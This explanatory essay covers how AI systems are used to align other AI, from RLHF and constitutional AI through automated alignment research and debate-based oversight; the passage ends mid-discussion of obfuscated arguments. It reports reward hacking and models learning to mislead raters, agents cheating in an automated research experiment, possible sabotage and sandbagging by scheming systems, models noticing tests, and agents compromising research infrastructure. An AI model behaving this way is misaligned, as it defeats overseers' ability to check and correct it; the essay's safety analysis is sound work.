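# Using AI to Align Other AI, and What Agreement Between Independently Aligned Systems Shows

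## What does it mean for one AI to align another?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, within acceptable values, including in situations that its training did not cover. At first, people did nearly all of this work by writing examples of good behaviour, rating a model's answers and looking for faults before release. Developers now use other AI systems for a growing share of this work, including grading answers, reviewing code, probing new models for bad behaviour and running experiments on training methods. An overseer is any person or AI that judges, trains or checks an AI system, so the term includes AIs that do any of these jobs for another system.

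The overseer may be more capable than the system it oversees, much weaker, or a copy of the same model. The reasons developers want AI help, and the risks of using it, both follow from how a language model gets its behaviour.

### From raw text to human preferences

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple numerical units joined by connections of varying strength. In pretraining, developers run the network through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths, or weights, to reduce its mistakes. For text, the task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). This stage takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but that doesn't make it useful. *Training language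 models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Models that had only been pretrained often invented facts, wrote toxic text or ignored the request.

In games, winning already has a score, so a model can be trained to maximise it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that writing a formula to score answers fails for language because nobody can reduce the desired behaviour to a simple number, and a poor formula encourages reward hacking, in which a system scores highly without doing what the formula's writers wanted. But people can often tell which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on that ability.

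Ouyang's team, at OpenAI, hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained its base model, GPT-3, to imitate them. Next the contractors ranked batches of four to nine model answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. From the rankings the team trained a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The gap between two answers' numbers fixes how likely a rater is to prefer one to the other:

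P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being the one a contractor prefers. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to fit these probabilities to the contractors' choices as closely as possible. In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

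That last step needs a brake. Only a tiny fraction of possible token sequences mean anything to a person, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, so a model that optimises too hard can drift into nonsense that the reward model happens to score highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model's outputs move away from those of the model before reinforcement learning:

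training reward = r(answer) − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

The constant β sets how hard the brake pulls.

Raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. But Ouyang and colleagues specify that they aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

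In the reinforcement learning step, the reward model scores the answers instead of a person. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) observe in *Constitutional AI* that ordinary preference training was in this sense already a step towards AI supervising AI. But people still provided every label used to train the reward model, so the method could be no better than their judgment.

### When raters cannot judge the answer

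A rater who can't follow a correct answer may mark it down, and may give a high mark to a wrong answer that looks convincing. The reward model then learns both mistakes, and the language model trains on them. This difficulty is usually called the problem of scalable oversight, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes as how people can reliably supervise a model that is more capable than they are. OpenAI described an early form of it in 2024, when it introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to find errors in ChatGPT's code. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the company said ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming subtler, which made the comparison task behind RLHF much harder for human trainers.

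How much damage this does in practice is not entirely clear. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long story. With one of the reward models they tried, preference training raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%, while the accuracy of the model's answers barely changed.

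Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then examined the code in a post for ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The reward model was never given the story, and the model in training was given a version cut so short that about 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it learned to give answers that sounded correct. When they supplied the full stories, along with a newer model and some smaller fixes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. This is a partial replication, because they reran only one of the settings and used no human raters. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. How strongly that incentive acts in a competently run training pipeline remains unknown, and the original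 figures are a poor guide to it.

Even on tasks that people can judge, researchers often don't examine the quality of the ratings. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which did not report in their methods sections how often raters agreed with one another.

### Feedback from a written constitution

Bai's team, at the AI company Anthropic, aimed to train a harmless assistant without having people label which outputs were harmful. They replaced that part of the human labelling with a model that applied a written set of principles, which they called a constitution. This was the first well-known case of an AI helping to align an AI in the ordinary sense of the phrase.

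The process starts with a model that people have trained only to be helpful, so it will help with nearly anything. The team gave it prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour. In the paper's example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi, and the model names an app that can do it. When told to identify what is harmful in its reply, the model writes that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When told to rewrite the reply, it advises against the idea. The team repeated this cycle of critique and rewriting four times for each prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time, and then trained a fresh copy of the base model on the rewritten replies.

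In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the newly trained model produced two replies to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model read both replies along with a principle, such as choosing the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give, and assigned each reply a probability. The team combined 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on them, and then followed the same steps as RLHF. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call the model in training the generator and the model giving feedback the evaluator, and note that the method has worked even when both start from the same model.

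Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels. The comparison slightly favored the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer replies that explained an objection over replies that dodged the question, whereas the older human labels came from a period when raters tended to reward dodging. The model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its rewrites were generally better than the originals. With too much training, the model became preachy and told people who had asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

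Bai and colleagues say the approach requires a supervisor that keeps up with the capabilities of the system it supervises and stays aligned itself. They also warn that further automating decisions could obscure them.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with *Claude's Constitution*, a long text that gives reasons for the behaviour it wants, because it expects a model that has learned the reasons to cope better with new situations. Anthropic also uses the new document more widely. Its model Claude consults the text to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and this material can go into training future versions of Claude, so one generation of the model already supplies part of the feedback for the next. Anthropic says the constitution is the final authority on how Claude should behave, but concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always match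 it.

### Four jobs an AI can do for another

One AI can change another's weights by giving it training feedback, as in constitutional training. It can also leave the weights alone and check the other system's outputs one at a time.

OpenAI's code reviewer is an example of one AI checking another's work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, trained a version of the company's coding model, Codex, to review proposed changes to a program, with access to the whole codebase and the ability to run it. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 outside requests a day. It commented on 36% of the changes that Codex had written by itself, and 46% of those comments led the author to alter the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. The developers take the similar rates as a sign that the checking still works. They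 also say that the writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model, and that they have no clean way to measure whether it is learning to evade its own checks. The rates can't show this either way, because a bug that both writer and reviewer miss produces no comment.

Auditing means examining how a whole model tends to behave. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguishes outer from inner alignment, which shows why auditing is needed. Outer alignment means that we would like a model that truly pursued its training objective, and inner alignment means that training produces a model that does pursue it. Better feedback improves the objective but doesn't show what the model has learned to pursue, so someone has to inspect the model. In several of the proposals Hubinger compares, a person does this for each new model with an earlier model's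 help. These proposals are built on amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with AI assistance, or debate, in which AIs argue before a judge.

Anthropic released a tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, and an auditor model plays it out with the target model. The auditor sends messages, simulates the results of the target's tool calls, and rewinds the conversation to try different approaches. A judge model then scores the transcript. The first published run tested 14 leading models on 111 scenarios and drew out deception, attempts to subvert oversight, and cooperation with misuse. Every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 has gone through Petri before release. A model can often tell from some artificial detail that it is being tested, and its behavior may then be a poor guide to how it acts elsewhere. The third version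 of Petri adds more realistic settings for that reason. A nonprofit, Meridian Labs, now runs the project.

The remaining job is to research new methods that people or AIs will use to train later systems. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model well on a weaker model's labels, a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and closed 23% of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results, and after five more days they had closed 97% of the gap. Some of them also tried to cheat, in one case by ignoring the teacher and having the strong model always pick the most common answer. The researchers caught and disqualified these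 attempts. An error in this kind of research could affect more systems than a bad label or a missed bug, because every system later trained with a faulty method would inherit the fault.

### What it means for two systems to agree

All four jobs end in a verdict, and a natural way to test a verdict is to check whether another system agrees. But people use "agree" to mean at least three different things.

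Two systems can give the same answer to a factual question and both be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested whether several models from OpenAI and Google could find mistakes in cancer research papers. A human reader had found four errors in how the papers presented their results. Two of the models caught one of these, a miscalculated percentage, but every model missed the other three, which were two wrongly drawn Venn diagrams and a mislabelled table. Four errors are a very small sample, but they show that models can all miss the same mistake. When asked to name a paper's limitations, the models gave answers that overlapped with one another far more than the human experts' answers did. However, the scorer was GPT-5, which was one of the models being tested, though it wasn't told which model it was assessing.

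Two systems may also make the same value judgment, such as that one reply is kinder or less harmful than another. These judgments have no answer key, and people often disagree about them. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained contractors, who worked from shared written instructions, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two models that matched on every such comparison would therefore agree more often than the people they learned from. That could mean the models had found a standard those people were trying to identify, or only that they had learned the same conventions.

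Two systems may also agree by taking the same action. An agent that finds evidence of fraud in a company's files can report it, tell its user, or carry on with its task. Two agents could condemn the fraud in identical words and then act differently. They could also act the same way for unrelated reasons, one because a rule forbids going outside the task and the other because it expects a report to do more harm than good. They would behave alike until a case arose in which following the rule and avoiding harm required different actions. Researchers can compare actions by running many models through the same scenarios, as Petri does, but they still have to guess the reasons.

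### The two questions

One question is whether alignment can pass from system to system. People might align a model well enough to trust it, use it to help align a more capable one, and repeat this past the point where they could check the work themselves.

The other question is what we can learn when systems agree after being aligned separately, whether by different teams or with different data, methods or moral principles. Such systems are independently aligned in the sense that the work on each was separate, but their mistakes may still be correlated.

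The two questions are connected because when one AI approves another's work, the two systems are agreeing. If both would make the same mistake, the approval is no evidence that the work is free of it, and the mistake can pass to the next system in the chain.

Dung and Mai consider ten hypothetical safety techniques, each with a one in ten chance of failing, where disaster requires all ten to fail together. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail in the same circumstances, it is one in ten, the same as with a single technique. In a theoretical comparison of seven real alignment techniques, which they describe as tentative, they find many shared ways of failing, but also notable variation.

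## Who proposes a chain of AIs aligning AIs, and how would it run?

Developers already use AI to grade, check and test other AI, but a chain in which each system helps to align a more capable successor is still mostly a plan. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this plan but calls it a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

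### One round of the scheme

A developer builds an AI system that can do useful alignment research, and tests it until the staff are willing to trust it with that work. The developer then runs many copies, which look for better ways to train the next system, write tests that might expose hidden faults in it, and monitor it during training. People and AIs together use the results to produce a safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the new system is to be misaligned. Developers may write this up as a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe to use in a particular way. If people accept the assessment, the new system starts working alongside the earlier ones, on research they couldn't do.

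People do less of the work in each round. At first people might choose every research question and rerun the important experiments themselves, leaving the agents to write code. Later the agents choose the questions too. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a version in which people hand over the main responsibility for research once agents outperform them at every relevant alignment task.

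Suppose a company has a system, A, that is about as capable as a strong research engineer. Copies of A find a training method that makes the next system, B, less likely to lie about its work, and they write the tests B has to pass. The staff can read the method and rerun the tests. B then does the same for C, but B's methods are harder to follow, so the staff ask A to explain them and ask other copies of B to look for mistakes. By the time D arrives, nearly everything people know about it comes through B and C.

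The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), reserves "hand-off" for the stage at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. Before that stage, agents could run the whole research process while people review the work as it comes out and step in only when they find a problem. This avoids making people the bottleneck, but it helps only if they can recognise the problems.

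### From a minimal viable product to Superalignment

Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, published an early version of the idea in March 2022 in "A minimal viable product for alignment", a post on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. The title borrows a software term for the most basic version of a product that is still useful. Leike thought that people might not be able to find a permanent solution to alignment, but that they might be able to build a system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones.

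Leike asked fairly little of this first system. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. It wouldn't need the open internet or any contact with the outside world. Its answers could even leave out things it had learned, as long as some of them were helpful. People would choose among its ideas, and Leike wondered how good the best of a hundred, or of a million, would be.

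All this assumes that judging an idea is easier than having one. Leike defended that assumption again in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, and applied it to alignment research. The 2022 post answers doubts about it by arguing that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI help, they won't be able to adopt a good proposal from a human researcher either, so doing without AI doesn't avoid the difficulty. That is a fair point, but a model's mistaken proposals may still be harder to catch than a human researcher's, because the model's training may have rewarded whatever persuades a judge.

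In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to pursue the idea, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the aim as solving alignment for superintelligent AI within four years by building a trustworthy, human-level alignment researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike told 80,000 Hours that nobody really knew how to align a system vastly smarter than people. He argued that the team didn't have to know, because aligning the next generation of models was a substantially easier problem, and that generation could help align the one after.

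Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team, which had lasted ten months. Leike went to Anthropic to continue the same kind of work. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that the team had never received the computing power OpenAI promised it.

### How much to ask of the first system

Later versions differ mainly in how good the first system has to be before people rely on it. In a February 2025 post, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, safety researcher Joshua Clymer argued that human safety researchers should aim to replace themselves with AI agents at least as competent and trustworthy as they are, and leave the problem of superintelligence to those agents. Clymer's agents would have to be good at judging ideas as well as producing them, whereas Leike's system could be useful with only occasional good ideas because people would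 pick them out.

Carlsmith also requires a lot of ability from the AI, but keeps the possibility of human supervision. Carlsmith's "alignment MVP" is AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Carlsmith argues for aiming at it by comparing two routes to an aligned superintelligence. On the first, people work out how to build one using only human labour. On the second, they build an alignment MVP and use it for the rest of the work. Building the MVP should be no harder than building the superintelligence, so if people could succeed on the first route, they could also succeed on the second. The second might also work where the first would fail, and Carlsmith expects it to be faster, but acknowledges that how much easier the MVP is to build is open to dispute. If neither route is viable, the remaining options are never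 to build superintelligence, or to find ways of enhancing human researchers first, for instance by emulating human brains on computers.

Carlsmith pays more attention than Leike did to which research people can check. Some work produces a number, such as a benchmark score, and anyone can see whether it went up. Much alignment research is more like ordinary science, where people can check a hypothesis against experimental data and test its predictions. But some of it is what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as arguing about whether a training method that works on today's models would still work on a model able to fool its testers. Nobody can safely run that experiment in full, so people have to reason about it, and Carlsmith notes that fields which work this way, such as philosophy and futurism, have a weak record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating the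 experimental work first. Developers would then put large amounts of that automated labour into better methods for judging AI research, and use those methods to decide how far to trust AI with the conceptual part.

Anthropic researchers proposed a more practical standard in a 2025 post, *Putting up Bumpers*. They would train a model, test it with several largely independent checks for misalignment, and retrain whenever a check raised a warning. They hypothesize, but aren't certain, that a few attempts will probably produce a model that raises no warnings, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned in the sense that matters. They expect this generation of models to take on the first "load-bearing" autonomous alignment projects, whose results later safety work would rely on, so they want to catch models that sabotage research or hide their abilities. The weakness is the assumption that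 the checks are largely independent. If they all miss the same kind of fault, retraining until none raises a warning will select for models with that fault.

Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), relies less on a single first researcher. It proposes using AI to help people judge outputs they couldn't judge alone. It also assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that capability won't make large sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort rise fairly smoothly. Every version of the chain needs this assumption, because a system can hardly confirm that a far more capable successor is aligned.

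### What the laboratories have automated so far

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a system that could advance both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. This is a broader target than the alignment researcher of 2023, although the company argues that one system could fill both roles. OpenAI says it has already reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday.

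A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finished, without human help, the tasks researchers gave them. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The rates also depend heavily on the job. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

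The "intern" still needs a lot of help. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. Researchers interviewed for the November report still complained about the agents' research judgment and "AI slop", but they also said Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

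Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude leads, where leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate was 26% in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year. It weights tasks by how much working time they would take a person, and it rests partly on Claude's own ratings. According to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report on KSL, Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work but wasn't fully autonomous in any part of it. About 30,000 agents were working on the main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic screens each of their actions before it goes ahead, and blocked about one in 47,000.

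An outside estimate supports the impression that progress is fast, though the headline figure alone makes it look more certain than it is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Without a controlled experiment to draw on, METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

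These figures all cover AI research in general, not alignment research alone. They are partly relevant to alignment because, as Leike observed in 2022, experimental alignment researchers spend most of their working time on the same tasks as other machine learning researchers. For example, an agent that can fix a broken training run can fix one for a safety team. The figures don't show whether an agent can tell a sound alignment idea from one that only seems plausible. Even Anthropic's experiment with nine copies of Claude, which did concern alignment, gave the agents a problem on which their results could be scored.

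### Does the first system have to be aligned already?

The scheme uses an aligned AI to solve alignment, which looks circular. If the first system is scheming, meaning it covertly pursues its own objective, it could sabotage its research, or deliberately do mediocre work and withhold its best ideas. Its successors would then inherit any flaws it had left in place.

Defenders answer that the first system only needs to be good enough for narrow work that people can check. If an agent proposes a change to training and reports that it halves how often a model lies about its test results, the staff can train a fresh model with the change and count the lies. The agent's motives don't affect that count. Carlsmith even considers getting top-level research out of scheming systems, but calls this "quite scary" and thinks it would require strong ways of judging the research itself.

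Given that answer, I don't think the circularity objection is a reason not to start. An untrusted system can produce a trustworthy result if someone else can test the result properly. But the scheme must eventually move on to work that people can't check, or they will never hand over anything important. They will then need reason to believe that an AI that did honest work on tasks they could check will also do honest work on tasks they can't. Carlsmith thinks behavioral experiments could provide powerful evidence of this if developers can rule out scheming, since a scheming AI would behave well in the experiments meant to catch it. So the objection applies again later in the chain, where the stakes are higher. Honesty may not be enough there either, because Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents that aren't trying to sabotage anything could still produce convincing but badly wrong safety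 assessments.

"Narrow" also has to describe what the system can access. Leike's 2022 research assistant could work without the internet, but the agents OpenAI used in 2026 ran inside its research infrastructure, and in July the company discovered that agents had compromised it. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs its training environments, and later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. An agent can damage the experiments it is supposed to run without having a grand hidden objective, and checking its final results provides little assurance if it can alter the systems that produce them.

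### Speed, spending and the case for slowing down

The plan depends on each new system being only a little more capable than the one before. But an AI that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research too, which Leike listed among the main downsides in the original post. The same labour that helps align the next system also brings it closer, and perhaps makes the jump in capability bigger. Leike replied that AI would automate machine learning research anyway, so building an alignment researcher wouldn't change the overall pace. That answers the objection that the plan causes the acceleration, but it doesn't explain how to keep the steps small.

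METR's estimate doesn't show that the steps between generations are growing, because it measures progress per month. A developer could respond to faster progress by training models at closer intervals, which would keep the steps small but leave less time to examine each one. DeepMind's continuity assumption allows for this problem, since capability could rise smoothly with research effort and still rise sharply over time if AI multiplies that effort. OpenAI says it cannot assume alignment will keep pace, and doesn't yet know how to safely reach AI that improves itself without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company hasn't reached that stage and that reaching it isn't inevitable. According to The Decoder, Anthropic is least certain whether alignment is solvable at that stage, because rare misalignment could compound.

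Carlsmith takes some comfort in the fact that AI companies will struggle to judge automated research of every kind, which should slow the automation of capability research too and give them a commercial reason to solve the problem. This comfort is limited because capability research has more measurable targets. A company that misjudges a new training method for capability also usually finds out from a disappointing model and tries again, but it may not discover a mistake about an alignment method in time.

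Even a trustworthy automated researcher is useless for safety if its owner puts it to work on something else. Carlsmith counts this among the most serious ways the plan could fail, and his only answer is that developers have to make the time and spend the money. The record so far isn't encouraging. OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to Superalignment. According to the Reuters report, in a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, as did 12% of what it used for research carried out by AI. The two companies were counting different things, and Anthropic's numbers are conservative because when work helped safety and capability equally, it classed that work as capability. The higher share where AI did the research is a good sign, but it is still small for a plan in which AI labour is supposed to help safety keep pace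 with capability.

Restrictions on one project can also free resources for another. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and required staff to run it in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power used by models of that class fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. OpenAI concluded that talks about pacing AI should cover where such computing power goes.

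A further objection concerns those talks. A government that expects AI to solve alignment in time has less reason to accept the costs of a slowdown, and a company can cite its plan as a reason to carry on. Carlsmith lists both worries among the risks of using AI for AI safety, as distraction from restraint and as complacency. The reply is that the plan needs a slowdown more than it replaces one, because the automated researchers must have time to work before the next system arrives. The companies have made both arguments at once. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules on the same September weekend that the company published its progress towards automated research. Anthropic has asked for a way for laboratories in several countries to pause together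 and verify that the others had stopped. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one company would only change who leads. Each company can therefore support a slowdown in principle and keep going until the others agree.

Automated research might also help bring about an agreement. Carlsmith suggests that automated researchers that fall well short of an alignment MVP could still produce evidence of danger, including evidence that the problem is too hard to solve in the time available. The evidence would have to reach people outside the company that produced it to do much good. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about Anthropic in November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

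## How can a weaker overseer judge a stronger system?

When each AI helps align the next, the people in charge soon face work they can't judge by themselves. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed three methods for people to judge such work with help from AI systems, including copies of the system being judged. Most later research on scalable oversight builds on at least one of these methods.

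Suppose an AI system has written a 300-page technical report concluding, from 99 experiments, that models trained with a new method lie less about their own work. A safety researcher has one afternoon to decide whether to accept it. The researcher doesn't know that the analysis on page 212 leaves out every test run that crashed, and that in most of those runs the model had claimed that everything worked. The summary doesn't mention the omission, and reading the whole report carefully would take weeks.

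### Iterated amplification: splitting the question

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed that a person answer a hard question by breaking it into easier ones and giving those to copies of an AI assistant. The researcher might ask one copy whether the statistics in chapter eight are correct, and another whether the experiments tested what the summary describes. Each copy reads the pages it needs, and the researcher combines the answers. Together, the person and the copies should judge better than either could alone. Developers then train the assistant to produce the team's answer on its own.

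In the next round the researcher has a better assistant and can ask it harder subquestions, so the team gives better answers, which the assistant is then trained to imitate. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for a person answering with access to a model M, and describes the method as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). M therefore helps produce the answers it is trained on. At the start M answers at random, so the person does all the work. If training goes well, the final model approximates the conclusions of an enormous team of copies of that person. It may reach them by different steps, because it learns to reproduce only the team's answers.

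Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. A hand-written program split the questions in place of a person, and a second model learned to imitate the program. The assistant learned almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems.

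The paper acknowledges that these experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. In the technical report example, an assistant that checks the statistics in chapter eight will find them correct, because they are correct for the runs that the analysis included. Somebody will find the flaw only if they think to ask whether any runs were left out.

### Recursive reward modelling: training the reviewers first

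*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from the reward model used in RLHF, the network that learns to score outputs as people would. It proposes using reward modeling recursively, so that each agent helps people evaluate the next. The first agents are trained for narrow reviewing jobs that people can judge directly, such as checking that a chart matches its data. These agents then help a person score whole reports, and the scores train the agent that writes the reports. That agent could in turn help people judge something larger, such as a research programme.

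They treat this as a form of iterated amplification in which the new agent learns from scores instead of imitating answers. Learning from scores lets the new agent write a better report than the person and the reviewers could have written together, as long as they can recognise that it is better.

The reviewing jobs have to cover everything that matters. If no reviewer looks for missing data, the writer gets a higher score when it leaves out awkward runs, and training may teach it to do so. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list of jobs and another look for gaps in it. They leave open whether small mistakes by the reviewers would grow as the chain gets longer.

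### Debate: paying one system to attack another

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Here one debater would defend the technical report and the other would attack it. The attacker says the result depends on leaving out the crashed runs, and the defender replies that those runs contain nothing usable. The attacker then shows the researcher a log in which the model reported success on a test that had crashed, so the researcher has to read only one page.

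Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. The complete case for the report is a tree with branches for every claim, objection and reply, and each debater picks the branch that helps its side most. A claim under attack is split into smaller claims, any of which can be debated in the same way, so debate is also recursive. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, where a beginner can't tell whether a champion program's move is good but can count the score after two copies of the program finish a game.

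Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether this is true in a given setting. The evidence must also be genuine, since the researcher learns nothing from a log that a debater could have forged. In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit, one at a time, to a weak image classifier. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

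### What the first theorems guarantee

Debate has attracted more theory than the other two methods, most of it borrowed from computational complexity, the study of how much computing different problems need. The theory replaces the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. On its own, H can answer only fairly easy questions. If a stronger system hands it a solution to check, it can settle a larger class called NP. Each further round of argument adds another layer. Written out for a question q, the first debater should win when

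∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, one debater can open with a statement x₀ and, whatever the opponent replies each round, has a next statement that eventually leads the judge to accept. If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

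Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. One debater states how many primes there are below a trillion, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and the opponent identifies a false one. The first debater then has to divide that half in the same way. After about 40 halvings they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

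The theorem guarantees that the right answer wins if both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues present the theorem only as an analogy. The assumption of unlimited computing power is particularly worrying because planting a flaw may take much less work than finding it.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In the simplest version of the protocol, one debater writes out its working in full, the other names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more computing than it would take to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the working, so a 300-page report would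 need no more of them than a 30-page one.

A second theorem covers judgments on which people disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI debater reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the other debater objects, human raters examine the study, and the first debater wins the challenge if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. The number of human judgments needed now grows with the square of K, which measures how much the final answer can change when the individual judgments change slightly. A correct claim wins at least 60% of such debates and a false one at most 40%, so the judge would repeat the debate and go with the majority. With 101 repeats, a 60% chance of the right verdict becomes about 98%.

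Both results require an argument that a patient person could have checked from beginning to end. A model that reaches a conclusion by recognising a pattern it can't describe has no such argument. The debaters must also be able to predict human judgments accurately.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the simple debate protocol, the honest debater wins by identifying the wrong step in the opponent's argument. A dishonest opponent can prevent this by making an obfuscated argument, one with so many parts that the honest debater knows something is wrong but can't find where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this problem and uses prime numbers as an example. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. The debater splits this claim into many smaller ones,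 each stating that the number has no divisor in a certain range. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding which range contains a divisor can be as hard as factoring the number, which may be beyond both debaters.

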